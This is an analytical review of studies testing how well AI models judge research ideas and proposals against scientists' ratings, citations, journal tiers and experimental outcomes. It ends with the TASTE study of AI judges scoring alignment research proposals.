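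The scientists' caution is understandable, because they were choosing what to work on themselves. A scientist who spends two years on a false hypothesis gains little from it, while a funder with hundreds of projects can support some that are unlikely to succeed. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses even though they rated them no worse, so willingness to pursue an idea depends partly on something other than its quality.

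### How the AI judges scored the same hypotheses

Bao and colleagues gave the same instructions and scale to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web before answering. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. The AI scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ideas very low marks. Encouraging the models to use the extremes increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

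A judge can score ideas within a narrow range and still correlate perfectly with scientists, for example by giving 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 to three ideas that scientists score 2, 5 and 8. But these judges had to use whole numbers, so they would have given all three ideas a 6 and lost the order.

A second test shows how much this mattered. It used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had scored one higher than the other, and counted a judge as right if it also scored that one higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about novelty only 30% of the time, worse than guessing, because ties counted as mistakes. When the researchers asked it directly which hypothesis was more novel, it was right 53% of the time. If it was also 53% accurate on the pairs it scored differently, it must have given tied scores to about 43% of all pairs. GPT-3.5 also failed to separate the climate proposals when it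 rated them one at a time, passing all of them.

The figure of 0.35 also somewhat understates how well the AI judges did. It pools strict and generous scientists, and a judge can't know which kind rated a given hypothesis. Only one scientist rated each hypothesis, and a single scientist's ratings are noisy. If those ratings are about as reliable as a single Norwegian grant reviewer's (0.18 to 0.29), a perfectly consistent judge that shared the scientists' idea of quality would reach only 0.42 to 0.54.

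### Training a model on the scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge, starting from Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download. They turned the scientists' scores into pairs in which a scientist had preferred one hypothesis to another, and trained the model on these pairs rather than on the scores themselves because one scientist's 6 may be another's 4.

Five hypotheses make ten possible pairs, but the researchers used only four for each scientist, pairing the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. When they used more, the model got nearly 90% of the training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones, a sign that it had memorised the examples. The researchers also left out ties.

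For each hypothesis, the model produces three scores, for novelty, feasibility and probability. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one option depends on the difference between the two options' scores. Let Δ be the model's score for the hypothesis that the scientist preferred minus its score for the other one, and let m be the gap between the scientist's own two ratings. The penalty for that pair is

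−log σ(Δ − λm)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the size of the gap counts.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a scientist rated one hypothesis 7 for novelty and the other 4, so m is 3. If the model scores them 1.0 and 0.2, the order is right, but Δ is only 0.8 and the penalty is 1.10. If it scores them 3.0 and 0, the penalty falls to 0.20. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty over all pairs and all three criteria, so the model learns to order the hypotheses as the scientists did and to put more distance between those they rated far apart.

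The table gives the share of new pairs that each judge ordered as the scientist had.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI judges, scoring each hypothesis separately | 30–43% | 36–41% | 43–55% |
| The same three, comparing the pair directly | 53–61% | 56–59% | 60–61% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

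Bao and colleagues report that their trained models scored higher than the rate at which human reviewers agree with each other, which they put at 61%. That figure comes from reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, mostly in computing, so it measures agreement about finished papers rather than hypotheses. Some of the trained models also scored below 61%. One trained on all fields together reached 57% on feasibility in biology, and one trained on chemists' ratings reached 48%.

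Even if the model beat reviewers in a fair comparison, that would not show it is a better judge. If the scientists' ratings are as noisy as grant reviewers', a perfectly consistent judge who shared the scientists' idea of quality would rank about 64–68% of pairs the same way as a given scientist. The trained models are already close to that.

The instructions also included the scientist's own hypotheses. Since scientists rated ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, the model could have done well partly by measuring how closely each idea resembled those hypotheses. A funder could supply a reviewer's publications in the same way, but the model would then be predicting that reviewer's taste. Other researchers have trained models on citations, which at least reflect what a field went on to use.

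### Stronger judges later in 2026

AI judges have improved quickly since the models that Bao and colleagues tested. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, built a system that generates ideas for AI research and had GPT-6 Astra score them. They checked its scores by having three experts rate 72 ideas on six criteria, including importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced each idea. Averaged over the six criteria, the experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Soundness was the only criterion on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

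In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 50 machine-learning proposals written by nine AI systems. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56. Scores from the best three of five AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

In a third study, an AI judge was well below the human level on quality but above it on novelty. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, asked three PhD students to rate 20 ideas about language technology. On quality, the students correlated with one another at 0.50, but GPT-5.6 Sol correlated with their average at only 0.31. On novelty relative to papers the judges were given, the AI's correlation was 0.68, against 0.42 among the students.

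### Why the figures differ

The usual comparison is between the AI judge's agreement with the average of several people and the agreement between two individuals, which makes the judge look better than it should. The last column of the table uses the ceiling formula from the first section to estimate how well one more person of the same kind would agree with that average.

| Study | Ideas | People with one another | AI judge with people's average | One more person with that average |
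|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yang and colleagues, six criteria | 72 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Liu, Tao and colleagues, quality | 50 | 0.56 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.63 |
| Wang and colleagues, quality | 20 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues, novelty against supplied papers | 20 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The first row assumes that the 0.59 is a correlation with the three experts' average. If it is the average of three correlations, one with each expert, the fair comparison is 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra did as well as an expert. On the fairer benchmark, the AI judges in the second study did slightly worse than a third expert would have. The 0.31 for quality is about half of what another student would have reached.

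The samples are also small. With 20 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true one from about −0.16 to 0.66, so the poor result on quality and the good one on novelty could both be largely due to chance. With 72 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.59 on a single criterion is compatible with a true one from roughly 0.42 to 0.72.

Stronger models seem to agree better with experts. Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges that Liu, Yang and colleagues tested, reached 0.43 on the same 72 ideas. But the gap between 0.43 and 0.59 is smaller than the improvement from 0.35 to 0.59 since Bao and colleagues' study, so model strength may not account for all of that improvement.

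The choice of experts may explain some of the rest. Bao and colleagues used scientists who had written a paper on the exact question. The 72 ideas covered 12 areas of AI research, and three people are unlikely to be specialists in all of them. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have matched the judgement of well-informed scientists from neighbouring areas. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, such reviewers' scores did not predict results, but specialists' scores did.

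All the ideas in the four studies came from AI systems, and each study used different systems. A narrower spread in the quality of ideas lowers any correlation, but nobody can tell how much the spread differed between studies. A judge's agreement with experts on these ideas also may not carry over to proposals written by people, which vary in other ways.

Experts and AI judges may also agree because both reward detail. Liu, Yang and colleagues had an AI system expand short descriptions of ideas into fuller plans without changing the core ideas. In one version of their system, the average score for soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the score for importance fell slightly. The 72 ideas that the experts rated were not in a common format, so some of the agreement may reflect how thoroughly each system wrote up its ideas. Consumers also tended to favor longer descriptions when they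 rated product ideas.

### Judging whether an idea is new

Bao and colleagues also had two AI judges score the hypotheses from 5,000 papers alongside AI-written ones. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for those from the papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The two sets scored almost equally on feasibility and probability.

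This could be a bias towards AI-written text, but there are two other possible explanations. The researchers had told the models to be creative and propose untested ideas, while the authors had chosen hypotheses they could test. The judges also rated novelty against a summary of the paper's introduction, and scientists write introductions to lead up to their hypothesis, which makes it seem less surprising. Bao and colleagues say the scores do not establish which hypotheses were more novel.

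The RINoBench benchmark allows a cleaner test because human reviewers had already graded the ideas. Schopf and Färber built it for *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) from 2022 and 2023 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept only papers whose reviewers had closely agreed about novelty, and combined the reviewers' scores into a grade from 1 to 5. A language model rewrote each paper as a research idea, without results. The benchmark has 1,381 ideas, each with about 25 related papers for comparison.

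Models do badly at predicting the exact grade. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-5.6 on the 277 ideas set aside for testing, and the best gave the right grade 34% of the time. Answering 3 every time would be right 31% of the time and miss by 0.86 grades on average, slightly less than any of the models. The models' grades did contain some information that a constant answer doesn't, because they had a correlation of up to 0.21 with the reviewers' grades.

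Newer models are better at telling the most novel ideas from the least. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, on ideas from the same benchmark. On average, the systems correctly ranked an idea that reviewers had graded 4 or 5 above one graded 1 or 2 68% of the time. Some may have remembered the papers from training, since they seemed to recognise 72% of the ideas with the top grade and only 33% of those with the lowest, but they did equally well on ideas they did not recognise.

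Zyskind's main experiment used 40 questions from papers that were accepted by a 2026 conference and appeared after the models were trained, so the models could not answer from memory. The systems could search earlier literature but not find the paper that answered the question. When Zyskind asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% of the questions as unstudied. But when he asked, as a researcher would, whether anyone had already studied the question, it plainly called the question open in only 8% of its answers. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but said that earlier work had done most of it.

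The six systems answered the yes-or-no question correctly 89–99% of the time on a mixture of studied and unstudied questions, so they were not just saying no by habit. When a question had already been studied, they said so in 88–100% of their ordinary answers. More capable models gave more accurate yes-or-no answers but more often failed to make them clear in their ordinary answers. Across 22 models, a general measure of ability correlated at 0.81 with the gap between a model's forced yes-or-no answers and what it said in ordinary prose.

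These results seem to contradict those of Bao and colleagues, whose judges were generous about novelty. The results may differ because Bao and colleagues' two judges saw only a summary of the background, while Zyskind's models saw closely related papers. When he replaced the closest paper with one that only shared the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. An AI judge may therefore overrate or underrate a proposal's novelty, depending on which papers a funder supplies.

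The form of the question also matters. Zyskind tested AI systems on 40 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question that a published paper had answered and a modified version that nobody had studied. The systems' novelty grades from 1 to 5 distinguished the two only 52% of the time, while their estimates of the probability that somebody had already studied the question did so 84% of the time. Building the written answer from the yes-or-no judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that were clear from 8% to 95%. Instead of asking an AI judge for a mark out of five, a funder should ask whether anyone has already done the work and which part remains undone. The funder will still need to decide whether the new part is worth doing.

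### Order of presentation

AI judges are more accurate when they compare two ideas directly, but their comparisons can be inconsistent. Bao and colleagues' AI judges often changed their judgment of which hypothesis was better when the researchers swapped the order of the two or asked which was worse.

A measured accuracy can hide a fault like this. Suppose a judge picks the first idea in 40% of pairs and judges the other 60% properly, with 68% accuracy. It will be right on half of the pairs it decides by position, so its overall accuracy will be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.68, or 61%. A funder can detect the fault by asking about every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judge's two answers will conflict on the pairs it decided by position, and the funder can count those as ties and send them to people. This doubles the cost, but AI judgements are cheap.

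### Preference for a model's own output

An AI judge may also favour ideas written by its own family of models. Liu, Tao and colleagues measured this by comparing a judge's scores for its own family's proposals with other AI judges' scores for the same proposals. The bias was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude 4.8. They therefore used Qwen, which their own system was also built on, as their main judge.

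This method can't detect a preference that all AI judges share. If every judge gave AI-written proposals an extra point for their style, no judge would stand out. A correlation with experts can miss the bias too. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 of the ideas that it scored, so adding the same bonus to every idea would not have changed the correlation. The bonus would matter a great deal to a funder choosing between AI-written proposals and ones that scientists wrote unaided. Testing for it requires human experts to score both kinds without knowing which is which.

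### Polling copies of one model

Asking the same model many times is a poor substitute for a large panel, because the copies share everything they learned in training and so make mostly the same errors.

The table uses the first section's formula for shared error, with an illustrative correlation of 0.59 between a judge's scores and true quality. The assumed correlation between two judges' errors is 0.9 for copies of one model and 0.5 for models from different developers.

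| Judges polled | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Three different models judge better than any number of copies of one model, and a hundred copies are hardly better than one. Polling copies still removes random errors, and varying how the question is asked can reveal the effects of order and wording.

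Some AI models give higher marks than others, so a funder needs to allow for this when combining their scores. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 score the quality of the same 900 ideas. The reliability of a single model's score was 0.20 when measured by whether the models gave the same marks, but 0.55 after allowing for how generous each was on average. The models ranked the ideas in roughly the same order, even though their marks differed. If each model scored a different set of proposals, those scored by the most generous model would have an unfair advantage. A funder can avoid this by having every model score every proposal, or by combining rankings instead of marks.

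The assumed 0.5 for different models may be too optimistic. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from the same developer's models were no more alike than those from different developers' models, possibly because the companies now train on similar text in similar ways. If the models' mistakes in judging are as alike as their ideas, adding a few human reviewers would improve the panel more than adding another model.

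## Models trained on which papers succeeded

The AI judge that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings can at best predict scientists' opinions. A model trained on the outcomes of earlier research might do better, because those outcomes can reveal where experts were wrong. Researchers have trained such models on papers' citation counts and on which journals accepted them.

### Learning from citation counts

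In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2.1 million papers posted online by the end of 2024 and made 720,341 pairs from them, about five in six in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow subject and about the same date, so neither had an advantage from being in a larger field or being older. The less-cited paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other and at most 70% as many.

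The model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It answers each pair eight times, and an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

across the eight answers. If two of the eight are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, they all get zero, so the model learns only from pairs that it sometimes gets wrong.

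Tong and colleagues tested the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted it as right only if it chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The table gives results for a judge built on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024, more cited | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
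| Papers from 2025, more cited | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints, more cited | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Conference submissions, higher review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Papers with more online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Another version, trained only on computer science, also improved in other fields, from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. The gain in biology, the subject in the table closest to most medical grants, was nine pairs out of 160 and could be luck.

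General models come close to the trained judge without being trained on citations. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test, 11 pairs in 1,000 behind the trained judge, and beat it in computer science by 87.5% to 83.5%. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The main reason to train on citations is therefore that it lets a small, cheap model match a large one.

The test pairs were also easier than the choices a funder faces. In both citation tests on Tong and colleagues' main fields, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser. The conference test compared submissions from the top and bottom tenth by review score, typically 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. If a judge's scores correlate with later success at ρ, and two papers' success differs by d standard deviations, the judge will order them correctly with probability

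Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given value. With an illustrative ρ of 0.6, that is 86% for papers two standard deviations apart but only 60% for papers half a standard deviation apart. Proposals near a funding line are mostly of the second kind.

### What citations reward

A paper can collect citations because its authors are famous or its topic is fashionable. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly picks a paper on an algorithm for training language models over one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. The winning paper came from the team that makes the Qwen models, so some of its citations may be due to the team's fame.

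Two controls address this problem. The first compared papers that had the same computer scientist as an author and came from the same quarter and subject (541 pairs). The second compared papers with closely similar titles and abstracts (245 pairs). Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge had learned something beyond names and broad topics. But it may have learned which approaches within a topic are in fashion.

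The 2025 test also measures early attention, because Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after the papers appeared. They acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first. The judge also reads the abstracts of finished papers, which usually include results on how well the method worked, whereas a grant applicant does not yet have such results.

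### Research pitches and journal tiers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) took more care to remove results. They chose 120 management articles from 19 journals. Experts on their team had sorted the journals into four tiers, and 30 articles came from each tier. An AI model rewrote each article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words covering the problem, the gap in earlier work, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution. They told the model to leave out the findings, authors and journal, and to keep the original's wording and level of sophistication without improving them.

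Judges had to name the tier from the pitch alone, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The human judges were 174 junior researchers and 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The editors and board members read eight pitches each and typically spent about two minutes on each pitch. To compare AI with the human judges, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their tiers.

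| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 general AI models | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Single editor or board member, on average | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

Each pitch got only about three editors' votes. The 41.6% covers only the 89 pitches where the votes didn't tie, while the fine-tuned model's score covers all 120. The editors agreed on exact tiers barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.05). But they agreed moderately on which pitches were better, with an alpha of 0.31 when near misses count as partial agreement, about as much as the Norwegian grant reviewers. They seem to have disagreed mainly about where one tier ends and the next begins.

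The general AI models had the same difficulty, but worse. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches was better, the gap between general and fine-tuned models mostly closed. Over 300 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after it, and GPT-5.2 chose correctly 78.7% of the time without fine-tuning. Much of the fine-tuned models' lead on tiers therefore came from learning where the boundaries between tiers are. GPT-3.5 had the same weakness in the climate contests. A funder that only needs to rank proposals would gain much less from fine-tuning than the jump from 31% to 59% suggests.

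The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a good guide to which of their answers were right. Gong and colleagues repeated the exercise in seven other social sciences, and the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence were right 94.6% of the time on average across all eight fields. They propose using the models to sort the clear cases and sending the rest to people.

### Hindsight in the pitches

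A pitch written from a finished article can reveal how the study turned out, even if it leaves out the results. One pitch in Gong and colleagues' paper is for a study of whether strong motivation to support one's family can lead to conflict at home. It ends with the claim that the key contribution lies in revealing the "dark side" of family motivation. The reader can tell from this that the researchers found one, which a proposal written before the study could not have reported.

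Researchers had also had time to sharpen the article's question after seeing their data, and journal reviewers may have made them sharpen it further. Gong and colleagues tested how much the models depended on this framing by cutting the pitches to 40–60 words. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so most of what it had learned to use was in the text that was cut.

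Pitches can also reveal the type of journal. The best fine-tuned model reached 85.5% in psychology but only 55.0% in public administration. The psychology list includes journals that specialise in reviews of earlier research, such as *Psychological Bulletin*, and a pitch for a review is easy to recognise. If most of these journals are in the top tier, as their reputation suggests, a model could get many pitches right without judging the ideas. Gong and colleagues kept these journals in the main results and left them out only in separate checks.

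Even a model that forecast journal tier perfectly would be predicting the decisions of editors and reviewers, who accept a paper partly for its execution and writing. Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on those decisions may inherit a preference for incremental work. The standards also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, and it assigned the top tier about 50% too often.

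Both studies also used only papers and pitches from research that somebody finished and wrote up. The models therefore had no examples of projects that collapsed partway through, although spotting such projects is a large part of a grant reviewer's job.

### Whether the models had already seen the answers

A language model trained on the literature up to this year may have learned which of last year's papers became famous. Its accuracy on old papers would then reflect memorization as well as judgement. Researchers usually can't check for this, because AI companies rarely publish their training data.

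The best protection against a model relying on memory is to test it on work that appeared after it was trained. Tong and colleagues did this with 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the Qwen model they started from. The trained judge scored 81.4% on them, compared with 83.4% on pairs from earlier in the year, so memory can't explain much of its success. All of Gong and colleagues' test articles appeared after June 2025, when their main models were already complete or nearly so, though drafts of some articles may have circulated earlier. Leaks are harder to rule out for the general models, but those models did badly at naming tiers, so any leak can't have helped them much there.

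In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six AI models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature from before 2026, then checked how many of the ideas appeared in papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Models trained before 2026 did better than later models that might have been trained on the new papers, so this exposure evidently did not help. Experts who rated proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no published paper. This suggests that the AI models had not found good directions that researchers had missed, although the experts may also have favoured what their field was already doing.

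### Scores before and after the work

Tong and colleagues also used their judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Other AI models preferred its ideas to the untrained version's in about four out of five comparisons, but nobody carried the ideas out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did carry ideas out in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, at considerable expense.

They used ideas from their earlier study, in which experts had scored proposals for language technology research written by people and by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-three researchers each received a random idea on a topic they knew, without being told whether a person or the AI had written it. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas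 came from, then scored the papers from 1 to 10, with four or five reviewers per paper.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the other group's on every criterion before the projects, but lower afterwards. With 43 projects, the final differences are too small to show which group was better, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant.

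The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. At the idea stage, reviewers often assumed the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Once they could see experiments, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six others called for evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores.

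Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas that scored higher within each group led to better projects. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. If, for illustration, a single review has a reliability of 0.25, noise in sets of four reviews would cap either correlation at 0.57. With so few projects, the true correlation could be as high as 0.32 for the AI ideas and 0.57 for the human ones. The experts were therefore poor at predicting which AI ideas would work out, but they may have done reasonably well on the human ideas.

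The researchers received ideas at random, whether or not reviewers had liked them, so range restriction is not the reason. However, all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. Such methods are easy to try, and their results are hard to predict.

### Forecasting the results of AI experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of benchmark results, which are easier to score than reviewers' opinions. The task was to say which of two methods compared in the same conference paper won on more benchmarks. Five experts voted on each of 45 pairs from their own area of language technology, and the majority was right on 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 (64.4%), though the seven-pair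 lead could be partly luck. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the same system scored 77%, and GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52%.

Papers nearly always report that their new method beats the old ones, so a model could do well by spotting which method is newer. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions. They tested it on 35 projects that researchers had carried out but not published, which rules out leakage. It was right in 63.6% of those comparisons. That figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy on real proposals, because their descriptions aren't written from finished papers.

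Current general models can predict the results of simple experiments without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models suggest changes to programs for eight data-analysis competitions, asked five models to predict the new scores, and then ran the changes. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions for the 269 changes explained 49% of the variation (a correlation of 0.70), and it correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 38% and 76%. All five models underestimated large effects, and none favoured its own suggestions.

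Accuracy varied widely between competitions. GPT-6 Astra accounted for 81% of the variation in one and 2% in another. A funder would therefore have to test an AI judge separately in each field, since a good average could hide a field in which it does no better than chance.

Part of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable, because the same experiment gives a different score each time it runs. *TasteVal* (2026), another test of this skill, measured that variation by running 24 experiments nine times each. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21, compared with 0.56 for predicting the best score so far.

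In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, which widened the range of outcomes and made them easier to predict. Grant applicants propose things they expect to work, so a judge's forecasts would probably correlate with the results at less than 0.70 even if the projects were as short and as easy to score as a data competition.

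## AI safety proposals: can AI judges match experienced researchers?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Proposals for it are unusually hard to judge because many concern systems more capable than any that exist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls research "conceptual" if nobody can check it by experiment or mathematical proof before having to decide whether to rely on it. He also counts philosophy and forecasts of the far future as conceptual, and thinks people have a poor record of judging such work. Mistakes may also do more harm than in other fields, because a developer who trusts a flawed safety argument may not get a second try.

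Much alignment research is easier to judge than this because it consists of experiments on existing models, which Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. The main test of AI judges on alignment proposals uses proposals for this kind of research.

### How TASTE works

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often AI models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. Their project was part of a fellowship at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They argue that if AI speeds up AI development, people may need to automate safety research too, which would require AI systems that can tell good research ideas from bad ones.

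Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for the fellowship, and worked out questions that might have prompted them. Baig and colleagues kept 45 questions, had Claude write many proposals for each, and selected three per question, or 135 in all, of about 280 words each. They filtered the candidates partly by an AI model's rating of how closely each resembled a human-written proposal, which they thought improved quality but reduced novelty.

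The judges were ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (a typical AI idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time, experienced researcher), and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They first spent about six minutes per proposal working alone. Then they met in pairs for about four more minutes per proposal, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

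Each question had two pairs of judges, and Baig and colleagues measured agreement between the pairs, which never talked to each other. This is a sensible design, because discussion among the simulated NIH reviewers had raised agreement within each panel but not between panels.

### What discussion and confidence added

Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores, well below the correlation for most grant reviewers. The proposals' narrow range of quality probably explains part of the gap, since one AI model wrote them all and the team had already removed the weakest.

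The table shows how agreement changed after discussion, by the confidence of the researcher whose preference the others had to match.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. But across all comparisons, agreement fell slightly after discussion. It rose only among the strongly confident judgements, which made up about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. That rise, from 59% to 68%, could be due to chance, because it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

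The team's best evidence that talking helped is a comparison with averaging. When they averaged two discussion partners' original scores, agreement with the other pair was 57%. Discussion seems to have helped more than averaging did, though these samples were small too.

An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause, using recordings of the researchers' conversations. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 9% to one not knowing about relevant earlier work, and 6% to both finding the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up most of these problems.

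Other disagreements were harder to settle. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Discussion may not settle a disagreement about future systems if neither person can prove the other wrong. In another 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

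### How the AI judges scored

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and, after discussion, had strong confidence in both scores. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Most pairs combined proposals written for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate how well researchers would do on the test, the team drew a score for each proposal from the other two judges and checked which was higher. These scores matched the correct answer 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

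The team tested 19 AI models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while the much newer Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%.

If 19 judges had guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%. The models' scores had almost exactly the same spread, so the ranking alone is very weak evidence that any of them can judge alignment proposals.

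The case for Fable 5 is a little stronger. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as the team let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined different questions. These results aren't independent, because they all use the same pairs, but together they suggest that Fable 5 has some skill. Anthropic has released newer models since the test.

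### What misled the AI judges

The order of the proposals affected the models' judgments, as it did when AI judges compared ideas in other fields. Swapping the two proposals changed the most erratic model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. For Fable 5 the change was 4 points, no more than when the team asked it the same question twice. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the team averaged each model's answers over both orders. A model whose answer depends on the order probably has no strong basis for choosing between the proposals.

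The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question that prompted it. Judges were told to assume that every proposal did this well enough and to focus on the quality of the idea. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written explanations relied mainly on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions were different.

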